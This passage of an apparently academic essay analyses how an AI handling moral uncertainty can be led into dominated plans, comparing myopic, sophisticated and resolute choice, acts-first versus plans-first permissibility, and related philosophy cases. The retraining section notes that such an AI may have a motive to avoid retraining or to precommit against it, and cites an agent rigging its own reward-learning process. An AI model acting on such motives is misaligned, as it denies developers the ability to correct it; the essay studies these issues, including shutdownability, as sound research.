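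The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to go right. The robot can't predict how many people the insulin would save, which is uncertainty about the facts. It could account for that by lowering its estimate of the insulin's value under utilitarianism, without changing its credence in utilitarianism. If the left room were still better according to both theories, the robot would go left.

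### Arguments, evidence and retraining

An AI's credences in moral theories could change in at least three ways. It could come across a new argument, as in Gustafsson's cases, or work one out for itself. It could also learn ordinary facts that bear on morality. In Podgorski's example, a wise friend, Ulrikke, volunteers every Saturday for whichever cause she judges worthiest. Finding her at a homeless shelter is some evidence for theories that prioritize relieving poverty. In these cases the AI's new credences reflect something it has learned, so the calculations above apply.

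The third way is retraining, in which developers change the model directly. From outside this may look the same, since the AI's credence in the worst-off theory still goes from 0.5 in March to 0.75 in April. But the calculations depend on credence tending to move towards the true theory, and retraining needn't move it that way. Developers might retrain a model to satisfy a regulator or please its users, or shift its moral views by accident while improving something else.

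This matters because it can lead even an AI that maximises expected choiceworthiness at a fixed rate to a worse plan. Suppose that in Case Three retraining, rather than an argument, raises one credence to 0.75, and let r be the probability that retraining favours the true theory. Going up at both points is then worth 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r on each theory, and going down at both is worth 2r + 6(1 − r) = 6 − 4r. If r is 0.75, as it would be for evidence that justified the new credence, going up is worth 4 and going down 3. If r is 0.5, retraining is as likely to favour the false theory as the true one, and going up is worth 3 and going down 4. Imaging gave these same figures, but here they are correct because the shift in credence is unrelated to the truth.

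The break-even point is r = 0.625. Retraining can therefore reflect some evidence and still produce a dominated plan, if it leaves the AI more confident than the evidence warrants. Developers usually have reasons for retraining a model, so r may often be well above a half. But nobody can measure it, because nobody can check which moral theory is true.

Retraining could also change the exchange rate. Suppose an AI closes the clinic while its rate is one third, retraining moves the rate to 3, and the AI then changes the ambulance order. It will have made the original bad pair of decisions, even if its credences stayed at 0.5 throughout. A guarantee that depends on a constant rate is of little use unless the developers know the rate and check that it hasn't changed. It is hard to see how they would do this in a model that has no explicit rate.

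Another difference arises if the AI can influence how it is retrained. In Gustafsson's cases, the AI can't affect what the philosopher has published. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to aim for while they are acting. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother will say banker, a goal worth 10 because it is easy to achieve, and that the father will say doctor, which is worth only 1. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point on either goal. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, although asking the father would have been better by the standards of both goals.

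Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can push its expected result in one direction. They prove that an agent that does its best under an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like the child's. In a simulation of a riggable process, the agent knew what the mother would say but walked over to ask her anyway, and scored 9.5 when it could have scored 9.9. They think any process that humans can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To fix this, they propose tying the goal to something the agent can't affect, such as the instructions people would have written if they had never switched it on.

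The child goes wrong by caring about whichever goal it ends up with. An AI that judges plans by its present credences doesn't have that motive, but it may still have a motive to avoid retraining or to commit in advance to a plan. Before retraining in Case Three, it has equal credences in its two theories, so it prefers going down, which is worth 4. If it expects retraining to be a coin toss, it can predict that its retrained self will go up, which is worth 3 and is therefore worse by both theories.

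## Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

An AI that expects its moral views to shift may disapprove in advance of what it will later do. Suppose that in Gustafsson's Case Two, the AI applies range normalisation to its four plans before it reads the philosopher's argument. The rule favours leaving both the clinic and the ambulances alone. After reading the argument, the AI applies the rule to only the decision in front of it, and the rule now favours a change. Decision theorists call an agent myopic if it doesn't foresee this reversal, sophisticated if it foresees the reversal and plans around it, and resolute if it keeps to its first plan.

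### Plans that an agent may not keep

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that people can abandon a spending plan even though nothing unexpected happens. Suppose someone always gives pleasures a weight of 1 in the current year, 0.5 in the next year and 0.4 in the year after. In 1956, pleasures in 1957 and 1958 count almost equally, so the person plans to spend similar amounts in both years. When 1957 arrives, its weight is 1 and 1958's is only 0.5, so the person spends much more than planned. Strotz proved that, in his model, people are sure to confirm their earlier plans only if they discount at a constant rate, as with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, where each year counts twice as much as the next.

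Someone who overlooks the conflict becomes what Strotz calls a spendthrift. Someone who notices it can precommit, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them, or can choose the best plan among those they would actually carry out. Strotz did not think it rational to follow an old plan just because it used to be the best.

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond illustrated the difference between naive and sophisticated choice with a potential addict, who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but won't want to stop after trying it. A naive person tries the drug and becomes addicted. A sophisticated person predicts this and never starts. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended a third style, resolute choice, most fully in a 1990 book. A resolute person tries the drug once and then stops, because that was the plan.

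Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of short-sighted agent. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would make. A naive agent picks the best available plan and starts it without considering whether it will carry it through. Neither predicts its own departures from a plan, so "myopic" can cover both here.

Resolute choice also differs from precommitment, which removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the everyday example of a worker who joins a pension scheme that charges a penalty for early withdrawals. A resolute agent keeps to its plan even though it could depart from it without penalty. An AI that could close the clinic but keeps it open because of its plan is resolute, whereas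 one whose developers have removed its ability to close clinics has been bound.

### A lock at a price

To see how the styles differ, we can give the AI in Case Two one more option. Before it reads the argument, it can hand both decisions to a board that will leave everything as it is. The handover loses 0.2 points on each theory, so this option is worth 3.8 on both. As before, the argument will raise the AI's credence in one theory to 0.6, and the AI will then face a change that is 1 point better on that theory and 3 points worse on the other.

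The values in the table are range-normalised across all five plans. On each theory, the best plan is worth 4.6 and the worst 2.8, so leaving both alone scores (4 − 2.8) ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67.

| Plan | Total-health theory | Worst-off theory | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over to the board | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.56 |
| Make whichever change comes up | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.33 |
| Close the clinic, but leave the ambulances alone | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.50 |
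| Keep the clinic, but change the ambulance order | 2.8 | 4.6 | 0.50 |
| Leave both alone | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |

The myopic AI sees that leaving both alone is the best plan, so it declines the handover, which would waste 0.2 points. It then reads the argument and applies its rule to the two remaining options. The rule now favours the change, and it would have done so after the opposite argument too, so the AI has followed the plan worth 3.4.

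The sophisticated AI predicts all this. Since it can't trust itself to leave things alone, it can only get 3.8 with the handover or 3.4 without it, so it accepts the handover. The resolute AI declines the handover, reads the argument, leaves things alone and gets 4. Both theories rank the resolute AI first, the sophisticated AI second and the myopic AI last.

The sophisticated AI would have given up any amount below 0.6 points on each theory to prevent its own later choice. It may even give up points to avoid reading a good argument about ethics. In Case Four, where the argument has no effect on which proposal comes up, an AI that acts on the argument gets 5.3 points and one that rejects both proposals gets 6. If the AI never reads the argument, its credences stay equal, and accepting and rejecting score the same under its rule. If it breaks ties by rejecting, it will give up almost 0.7 points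 on each theory to avoid reading the argument. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, lists such negative values for information among the faults that resolute choice can prevent.

A resolute follower of My Favourite Theory would adopt a different plan. The AI starts with equal credence in the two theories, and the best plan according to each is to follow that theory throughout. The AI therefore picks one of these two plans, each worth 4.6 on the theory it follows and 2.8 on the other. Neither plan is dominated, but each commits the AI to one theory whatever it reads.

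For an AI that maximises expected choiceworthiness at a fixed exchange rate, myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice give the same result here. After reading the argument, the AI still ranks the plan it made beforehand highest, so it doesn't need the handover or resolve.

### When foresight isn't enough

Sophisticated choice doesn't always prevent dominated plans. The three-theory case that defeated My Favourite Option can be rearranged to follow what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Upfront Money Pump. The AI has a1 and knows that it will get up to three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the series.

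1. It can switch to a1 minus, the slightly worse version of a1.
2. If it declines, it can switch to a2.
3. If it declines again, it can switch to a3.

The AI works backwards from the last offer, which it would accept because T2 and T3 rank a3 above a1. Declining the second offer would therefore lead to a3. T1 and T2 rank a2 above a3, so the AI would accept the second offer. Declining the first offer would therefore lead to a2. T1 and T3 rank a1 minus above a2, so the AI accepts the first offer and ends up with a1 minus, although it could have kept a1 by refusing every offer.

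Some philosophers distrust this kind of backward reasoning because it can require an agent to predict that it will choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson designed the Upfront Money Pump to rely on a weaker assumption. Every choice the reasoning recommends ends the series, so the AI never has to act after a mistake.

A resolute follower of My Favourite Option would compare all the outcomes at the start. It would rule out a1 minus, choose one of the other three and refuse any offer that didn't fit its plan.

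### The case for keeping to the plan

The simplest argument for resolute choice is that it lets an agent avoid strategies that are worse than another available one. Jaffray interprets it as cooperation between the agent's successive selves to avoid such strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier make the more ambitious claim that being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, even when it recommends an act that doesn't best serve them.

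Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a hard test for resolute choice. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, but you can't easily intend to drink it if you know you will have no reason to when the time comes. Gauthier and McClennen say a rational person would form the intention, take the money and drink the toxin, but many people think drinking it would be absurd.

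The AI in Case Two has more reason to follow through on its plan than the toxin drinker does. By the afternoon, everyone agrees that drinking the toxin will only do harm. When the AI keeps the clinic open, it still has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which this is 3 points better than closing it. Someone who refuses to drink the toxin could therefore accept resolute choice for the AI.

Michael Bratman's defence of planning fits the case less well. He thinks a rational planner should generally avoid changing a plan in ways it will later regret. This suits someone tempted to spend their pension savings, because the temptation passes and they are later glad they resisted. But a good argument in ethics doesn't fade as a temptation does. After the AI has kept the clinic open, its credence in the total-health theory is still 0.6, and it may never be glad that it held back.

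### Keeping a plan while learning

Gustafsson's first objection is that a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory must ignore new moral evidence, which doesn't seem conscientious. This is a strong objection to that rule. In Case Two, an AI that starts out favouring the total-health theory would have to keep following it, however well a philosopher argued against it.

But a plan can specify in advance how to respond to evidence. Suppose the argument is equally likely to be weak or strong, whichever theory is true. A weak argument raises the AI's credence in the theory it supports to 0.6, and a strong one raises it to 0.8. A change made after a weak argument is worth 3.4 on each theory, as before, and one made after a strong argument is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. The AI can therefore do better than it would with any fixed response.

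| Plan | Value on each theory |
|---|---|
| Make the change after any argument | 3.8 |
| Never make a change | 4 |
| Make the change only after a strong argument | 4.1 |

Range normalisation picks the bottom plan if the AI applies it to all the plans at the start. In the original case, the AI considered a shift of 0.1 beforehand and left everything alone because it judged the shift too small to justify the risk.

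When the AI normalises the two theories at the start, their ranges are equal, so one point on the total-health theory counts the same as one point on the worst-off theory. If the AI remembers this exchange rate, it will follow the best plan by updating its credences after any argument and choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted average. It doesn't need a list of every argument it might read. Under range normalisation, being resolute therefore means keeping the original exchange rate instead of recalculating it at every decision.

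Jaffray points out that resolute agents generally can't use dynamic programming, which solves a decision tree by working backwards and finding the best choice in each part separately. Comparing whole plans instead can be impractical, since thirty decision points with two options each can produce more than a billion plans. Jaffray proposes versions of resolute choice that stay manageable. Range normalisation also avoids the problem, because the AI can work backwards to find each theory's best and worst plans, set the exchange rate from them, and work backwards again to find its own plan. Borda scores don't allow this, since they depend on how many plans each theory ranks above and below a given plan.

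Even this method can't prepare the AI for a moral theory it has never considered. If the AI reads an argument for one, it has no exchange rate for that theory and must make a new plan.

### When the plan begins

Gustafsson's second objection is that resolute choice gives one moment a special status. He asks why a plan's value, as the agent calculated it earlier, should matter later.

The moment at which the AI's plan begins can greatly affect what it does. Suppose that a year before Case Two, the AI chose the site for a hospital, which made a difference of 10 points on the total-health theory and none on the worst-off theory. If its plan begins after that choice, each theory's range is 1.8, and the AI leaves both the clinic and the ambulance order unchanged. If its plan begins before the choice, the range on the total-health theory is 11.8, so one worst-off point counts for about 6.6 total-health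 points. Because the plan then includes a hospital that is already built, the AI keeps the clinic open but changes the ambulance order if that decision comes up.

A resolute AI needs a starting point to choose among the undominated plans, but almost any starting point will let it avoid the dominated one. From any moment before the AI reads the argument, both theories rank leaving everything alone above making whichever change comes up. The two versions of the AI adopt different plans, but neither plan is dominated.

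Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) notes that people who work on AI alignment discuss an informal version of resolute choice under the name "updatelessness". An updateless agent asks which plan would have been best before it learned what it now knows, and does its part in that plan even if it never made the plan at the time. Suppose a developer switches the AI on just after the argument appears, with a credence of 0.6 in the total-health theory. If being resolute means keeping one's commitments, the AI has none and may close the clinic. An updateless AI keeps the clinic open, because that was part of the best plan from an earlier point of view.

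The updateless version doesn't depend on when the AI made a plan. But it replaces the real starting point with an imaginary one, and someone must still decide whether the hospital belongs in the plan.

### Options that are no longer available

The third objection is that resolute choice breaks separability. When the AI decides about the clinic, its exchange rate depends partly on the ambulance decision, although it can no longer face that decision.

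The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that separability amounts to assuming agents have no memory. In an online exchange, Gustafsson answered a similar objection by saying that memory isn't the issue. An agent may remember a lost option and still have no reason to let it affect the present choice.

The economist Mark Machina offered a well-known counterexample to separability. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than pick. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now wants Abigail to have the treat, although nothing has changed except that Benjamin can no longer win the toss. Gustafsson answers that fairness is part of the outcome. Giving Benjamin the treat after he lost a toss differs from giving it to him after he won one, so the mother can respect separability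 and still abide by the toss.

This answer allows an AI to give weight to its past when its moral theories do. Under a theory that counts broken promises as bad, closing a clinic the AI had promised to keep open scores lower. But the total-health and worst-off theories evaluate outcomes only by health, so neither gives any weight to whether the AI keeps to its plan.

Gustafsson then considers three ways to understand a resolute agent and raises a problem for each. If the agent prefers to depart from its plan and follows it anyway, it acts against its own preference. If it has changed its preferences to fit the plan, it has abandoned the ones that caused the trouble, which suggests something was wrong with them. And if it values keeping to the plan for its own sake, it reasons like someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

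These criticisms suit a person with settled preferences better than an AI using a rule for moral uncertainty. The AI in Case Two has no overall preference about the clinic until it applies a rule. If it applies range normalisation once, at the start, and keeps the resulting exchange rate, then keeping the clinic open is better by its own standard, and it isn't resisting a preference for closing it.

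The AI still violates separability, because two AIs with the same credences and options could act differently if they had set their exchange rates in different circumstances. But Gustafsson himself concludes that an arbitrary exchange rate may be the best we can do, provided the agent sticks to it. An AI that bases its rate on the plans it once had seems no worse off than one that picks its rate arbitrarily.

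### Agents with gaps in their rankings

A similar dispute concerns agents that can't rank every pair of options, such as Kay with her beach holiday and her painting course. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) calls such a case a preferential gap.

An AI has many such gaps if it can't compare points across moral theories and ranks one plan above another only when every theory does. It can't rank closing the clinic against keeping it open, since the theories disagree. But it ranks doing nothing above the plan of closing the clinic and also changing the ambulance order.

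Thornley is interested in gaps because of a proposal for making AIs that let people shut them down. Roughly, an AI with no preference between being shut down sooner and later would have no reason to interfere with the off switch. There is a standard argument that gaps make AIs incompetent, which would make the proposal less attractive. An agent that prefers A to A minus, but can't rank either against B, may make the same losing swaps as Kay, from A to B and then from B to A minus.

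The agent's preferences allow it to trade A for B and then B for A minus, which it ranks below A, but don't require it to. Thornley suggests that the agent adopt a policy of never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it would then refuse A minus and keep B.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided they are transitive and the agent can foresee its choices. The proof is short for three options. Suppose the agent turns down A to choose between B and C.

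1. Since the agent used foresight, at least one of B and C isn't worse than A. Otherwise it would have taken A.
2. Suppose B is worse than A. The policy then requires C.
3. This would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B.
4. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, so both B and C would be worse than A. This contradicts the first step.

The policy also solves the original health-service case. When the AI closes the clinic, it turns down the plan of changing nothing. A year later, changing the ambulance order would complete a plan that both theories rank below changing nothing, so the AI keeps the order as it is.

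Petersen proves more general results for agents who find the plans that are acceptable now and drop any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Both naive and sophisticated agents who follow this rule avoid dominated plans, although the proof for naive agents under uncertainty assumes that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent would do afterwards. Resolute agents avoid dominated plans because they never follow a plan that looked worse from the start.

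Gustafsson replied to Thornley that the policy is an old form of resolute choice, one he had already criticised in his book. He argued that once the agent has given up A, nothing still available is better than A minus, so the agent has no reason to rule A minus out. He added that avoiding losses can't fully justify the policy, since an agent could also avoid them by having no gaps.

Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks whether advanced AIs must end up without gaps. To show that they need not, it is enough that an AI could follow the policy. Even on Gustafsson's view, an agent that can't rank B against A minus does nothing irrational by keeping B. It would break separability only if it regarded choosing A minus as irrational. A developer could therefore give an AI a habit of keeping B without claiming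 that rationality demands it.

Thornley's policy can have ugly results, as Broome's story of Abraham shows. Once Abraham has set out for the mountain, turning back is worse than never having set out, an option he turned down. Under the policy, he must therefore go on and kill his son. Thornley's proof assumes that preferences stay the same, so if Abraham comes to prefer turning back along the way, the policy conflicts with his preferences.

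In Case Two, Thornley's policy isn't enough, because the AI hasn't turned anything down when it reads the argument. It must already have chosen a plan that covers both pieces of news. If the AI treats both options as permissible whenever its theories disagree, it can follow that plan without choosing anything that every theory ranks lower. But it needs some other way to choose among the three undominated plans. A ranking based on unanimity also ignores the AI's credences, even if it is 99% sure of one theory.

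Some people doubt that an AI could keep its gaps for long. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, reports an argument that agents with gaps tend to commit in advance, or modify themselves, in ways that fill the gaps. Commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth adds that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had no gaps. Petersen replies that the agent's choice doesn't reveal a preference, since it might choose differently if it faced the same options again. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water walks towards the hay. We can then predict that it will eat, but it still doesn't prefer hay.

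Both descriptions fit Case Two, where each of the three undominated plans is also best under some fixed exchange rate between the theories. Someone watching the AI follow one of these plans could not tell whether it had compared the theories or merely picked a plan and kept to it.

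## Whether permissibility belongs to acts or to plans

An AI can apply its rule for moral uncertainty to single acts or to whole plans. MacAskill and Ord (2018) leave the choice open in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, where the options "could be acts, or they could be plans of action". That is reasonable for a general framework, but in practice the choice can change what is permitted. The health-service AI's threshold allowed the bad pair of decisions when applied to acts but excluded it when applied to plans. Resolute choice and its rivals are methods for working through a decision tree, and they don't settle whether "permissible" describes acts or plans.

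There are two simple views.

- Acts first: an act is permissible or impermissible on its own merits, in the situation where the agent performs it. A plan is permissible if every act in it is.
- Plans first: a plan is permissible or impermissible on its own merits. An act is permissible if it is part of some permissible plan.

Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, defends maximalism, a version of the plans-first view. One option entails another if the agent can't do the first without doing the second, as baking a pumpkin pie entails baking a pie. An option is maximal if no other option entails it, except those morally equivalent to it. Maximalism tests only maximal options for whatever makes options right, such as having the best consequences. Any smaller option is permissible if and only if a permissible maximal option entails it. The opposing view, which Portmore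 calls omnism, applies the same test to every option, large or small. He thinks most moral theories are versions of omnism and need revising.

The problem with testing both acts and plans for permissibility goes back to 1968, when Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains the argument with Tom, a teacher who would do the most good by opening a window and shutting a door. If Tom ought to do both, he ought to do each. But then each must do more good than any alternative, so opening the window must do more good than shutting the door, and vice versa. Lars Bergström replied that these aren't alternatives, since Tom can do both.

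Portmore's example is harder to dismiss. A doctor can inject a patient with the proper dose of a drug, which would be best, inject an improper dose, which would kill him, or do nothing. She is forming the intention to kill him, so if she injected him, she would use the improper dose. If every option is judged by its consequences, she ought to inject the proper dose but also ought not to inject him. Maximalism judges only complete options this way. The proper dose is permissible, so injecting him is permissible too, and her bad intention doesn't excuse her from treating him.

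*Maximalism and the structure of acts* argues that Kantians, as well as consequentialists, can face this problem. An act might have whatever feature makes acts permissible while something that the act implies lacks it. Yet anything that a permissible act implies is plausibly also permissible.

### Permissible parts of different plans

Maximalism alone doesn't prevent the health-service AI's bad pair of decisions, although it seems well suited to the case. The plan of only closing the clinic and the plan of only changing the ambulance order both meet the AI's threshold, since each is 50% likely to be permissible. Each act is therefore permissible as part of one of these plans, even though the plan of doing both is impermissible.

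So the AI must ask whether some permissible plan contains the new act together with everything it has already done, and it must judge the plans from the start. If it waits until the clinic has closed and compares only the remaining plans, the worst-off theory gives −2 to changing the ambulance order and −3 to leaving it alone. The change is again 50% likely to be permissible, and the AI completes the bad pair. Judging plans therefore helps only if the AI doesn't re-evaluate them afresh at each decision, which makes this approach close to resolute choice.

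The blog post *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009) discusses a similar-looking medical case. A patient needs either of two drugs, but the combination is lethal. The doctor may give either drug but not both, and Portmore takes this to show that a moral theory must judge sequences of acts. The post disagrees, because someone who judges acts first can say that once the doctor has given one drug, giving the other is wrong, since it would kill the patient. This reply works for the drugs but not for the health service. Changing the ambulance order has the same effects whether or not the clinic has closed, so judging the later act alone doesn't reveal the problem.

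### Two skiers and one bullet

The best-known difficulty for the acts-first view is the case of the two skiers, from Smith and Jackson's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Shooting either skier falls within the agent's 5% limit on the risk of killing an innocent person, but shooting both carries a risk of about 8%. If the agent ought to take each shot and ought not to take both, the limit conflicts with a principle most people accept, that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both.

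Tarsney answers on behalf of deontologists, who think some kinds of act are wrong even when they would prevent more acts of the same kind. Under his proposal, Minimalism, the value an option might have determines whether it is permissible only when the option belongs to a single choice. If a combination of options from several choices has a moral status, that status comes from the status of each option. The agent ought to shoot each skier and therefore ought to shoot both. The 8% doesn't count against shooting both, because the threshold doesn't apply to pairs.

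Tarsney bases this on how deontologists treat trade-offs. Suppose that telling a lie now is the only way to avoid a situation in which you would certainly tell five equally wrong lies. A deontologist says you still shouldn't lie now. On Tarsney's reading, such a theory applies to each choice separately and doesn't require you to minimize your total wrongdoing, so it provides no measure of how good or bad a combination of choices is.

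Tarsney argues that a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet still makes two choices, even though he seems to make a single choice with an 8% risk. He imagines a device with four buttons: one sends a friend a white lie about a haircut, one steals $1,000 from a large corporation for charity, one does both, and one does neither. You press only one button, but you decide both whether to lie and whether to steal. Tarsney suggests, without claiming a worked-out account, that an agent makes as many choices as there are things the agent can control independently.

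This has a new odd consequence. If the marksman can only hit both skiers or neither, he has one choice, and its 8% risk is too high. He may therefore shoot both with a single bullet only if he could also have shot them separately. The same happens to the health-service AI if the city council tells it to make both changes or neither. On both theories, making both changes is worse than making neither, so the package has no chance of being permissible and fails the AI's threshold. If the council split the package into two votes, each change would meet the threshold.

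Tarsney admits that this is a serious problem, but thinks that anyone who accepts absolute prohibitions must accept something like it. Suppose an agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand agents may each do it, and so may one agent on a thousand separate occasions. The agent may also take all thousand risks at once by pressing a master button that has the same effect as pressing a thousand separate ones. Next we remove the separate buttons, then link the risks so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and finally tell the agent their names. If none of these changes makes the act impermissible, the agent may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolute prohibition was supposed to rule out. Tarsney thinks the least bad place to stop the argument is the step where removing the separate buttons turns a thousand choices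 into one.

Minimalism is much less attractive for an AI that also takes consequentialist theories seriously, because those theories evaluate combinations of acts. In the case of the three proposals, Minimalism implies that the AI ought to accept them all, because My Favourite Option requires accepting each one, even though every theory ranks rejecting all three higher. Tarsney's reason for ignoring the total was that the agent's theory doesn't supply one, but in this case all three theories do.

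### Pressing a button a zillion times

A debate about how to add up harms raises the same question without relying on a risk threshold. Partial aggregation is the view that many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if each is comparable to it in seriousness. On this view, enough people losing the use of their limbs could outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. Joe Horton argues against partial aggregation with three cases, which Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* restates in slightly simpler form.

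1. You can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one in a zillion chance that someone else will die. It seems you should snap, since people run such risks whenever they drive to buy someone an aspirin.
2. You can cure a zillion headaches by snapping your fingers, but one random person out of another zillion will certainly die. Partial aggregation forbids this.
3. You walk down a corridor past a zillion buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives one other person a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. At the end someone draws a ticket, and its holder, if there is one, dies.

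Pressing any one button is just like snapping in the first case. Pressing them all has the same result as snapping in the second.

Wu distinguishes three questions: whether you may press a particular button, whether you may carry out the whole sequence of presses, and whether you may choose its outcome over the alternative in a single decision. Horton's argument needs principles by which a yes to each question implies a yes to the next. Wu thinks a partial aggregationist should reject some of these principles, and shows that the conflict doesn't depend on risk. In Wu's example, on each of three days, you can save only one of two groups of islanders from the losses in the table.

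| Day | One group | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life |
| Total | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers |

Suppose that twenty arms outweigh a life, twenty fingers outweigh an arm, and no number of fingers outweighs a life. You should then save the group on the right every day, but saving the group on the left every day would prevent exactly twice as much of every kind of loss.

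Wu describes two ways to respond. From the Immediate Perspective, only the people your present choice affects give you reasons. On Monday you can't do anything for Wednesday's islanders, so they don't affect what you should do. From the Planning Perspective, you compare the results of all the sequences open to you and carry out one of the best. The right-hand column is acceptable from the Immediate Perspective, and the left-hand column from the Planning Perspective.

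Horton objects to both perspectives. Suppose that on Monday you could also save all three left-hand groups at once, or all three right-hand groups. The Immediate Perspective would now require you to save the left-hand groups, even though it would have you save the right-hand groups if you had to choose in three steps. Now suppose you have a weak heart and may die on Monday night. On the Planning Perspective, you should save the arms on Monday if you will face only that choice, but the two lives if you will survive to face all three. It seems absurd that whom you should rescue on Monday depends on the health of your heart.

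Wu replies that each objection assumes the other perspective, and that we should simply decide which perspective governs the case. This answers Horton's charge of contradiction, but anyone who finds both objections compelling still faces an uncomfortable choice between the perspectives.

According to Wu, most theories avoid this problem because the two perspectives agree whenever there are finitely many choices and pairwise preferences don't form a cycle. But as the value pump showed, My Favourite Option can produce a cycle from theories that each rank options consistently. The two perspectives can therefore disagree for an AI that is unsure which theory is true, even when they agree under each theory it considers.

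On ordinary views about sacrifice, too, a plan can be forbidden even though each act in it is permitted, and a plan can be optional even though each act in it is required. You may refuse to give up a zillionth of a dollar so that a stranger can gain a dollar, but if you refuse a zillion times, you have denied a dollar each to a zillion strangers to save yourself one dollar. In another of Wu's cases, you should always accept one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but you don't have to accept the decades of pain that enough of those seconds would add up to. The acts-first view is therefore too lenient in the first case and too demanding in the second.

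### Professor Procrastinate

Judging whole plans raises the question of which plans count. In a case Holly Smith introduced in 1978, a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student will get no job. She could review the paper, but if she agrees, she will freely put it off and never do it.

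Possibilists say that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform over her life. Actualists say that she ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if she declined than if she agreed. Both sides accept that she can review the paper, but they disagree about whether a plan that she could carry out, but won't, affects what she should do now.

The main argument for actualism is that possibilism can require an act that leads to disaster. We can raise the stakes by supposing that the student will commit suicide if no job offer comes. Under possibilism, Procrastinate still ought to agree, even if it is certain that she won't do the review. A friend who knew her well would surely tell her to decline. Possibilists reply that the friend should give whatever advice works best, even if it is false. Fred Feldman compares this to telling a contrary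 child to turn left when hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right. Possibilists add that Procrastinate has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't do the review. This makes the view less alarming, but the conditional obligation is then the one she needs to know about.

Possibilists argue in turn that actualism lets people's own vices excuse them. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help because he is the sort of person who wouldn't. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill the one. Possibilism also preserves the simple principle that if you ought to agree and review, you ought to agree.

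But possibilism can be lenient about vice too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Apathetic Andy, who could spend tonight either playing video games or reading Peter Singer, and could give money to charity tomorrow either way. In fact, he will give only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits him to play games tonight, since playing and then giving is one of the best plans available to him. Actualism requires him to read, since he won't give otherwise.

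Some philosophers accept both verdicts. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter think Procrastinate ought to agree and review if we consider everything she could do over time, but ought to decline if we consider only her immediate choice. They therefore deny that if you ought to do two things together, you ought to do each of them. Michael McKinsey instead ranks her obligations, with agreeing and reviewing as primary and declining as secondary. Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, also use two moral "oughts", hoping to keep the benefits of both views. These positions describe the case well, but Procrastinate still has to answer the student and needs to know which "ought" to act on.

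Securitism, the main intermediate view, limits an agent's options to the plans she can secure now. Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism* defines a set of acts as securable for an agent now if she can form an intention now that would lead to those acts. If Procrastinate would do the review if she firmly decided today to do it, she ought to agree and make that decision. If no decision today would make any difference, the review isn't one of her options and she ought to decline. Portmore defends a version of securitism on which the maximal options contain only what the agent can secure, so a maximalist need not be a possibilist.

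Securitism seems the most useful of these views for someone who has to act, because it judges Procrastinate by what she can bring about now. But it has trouble with future acts. Jacob Ross imagines Sally, whose excellent character kidnappers will corrupt. Whatever she intends now, in five years she will kill at least one person, although she will be able to kill nobody when the time comes. Portmore's view implies that, as of now, she ought to kill exactly one person in five years, but that in five years she ought to kill nobody. Ross avoids this by judging each later act according to what will be up to her when she performs it.

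### An AI that may not finish what it starts

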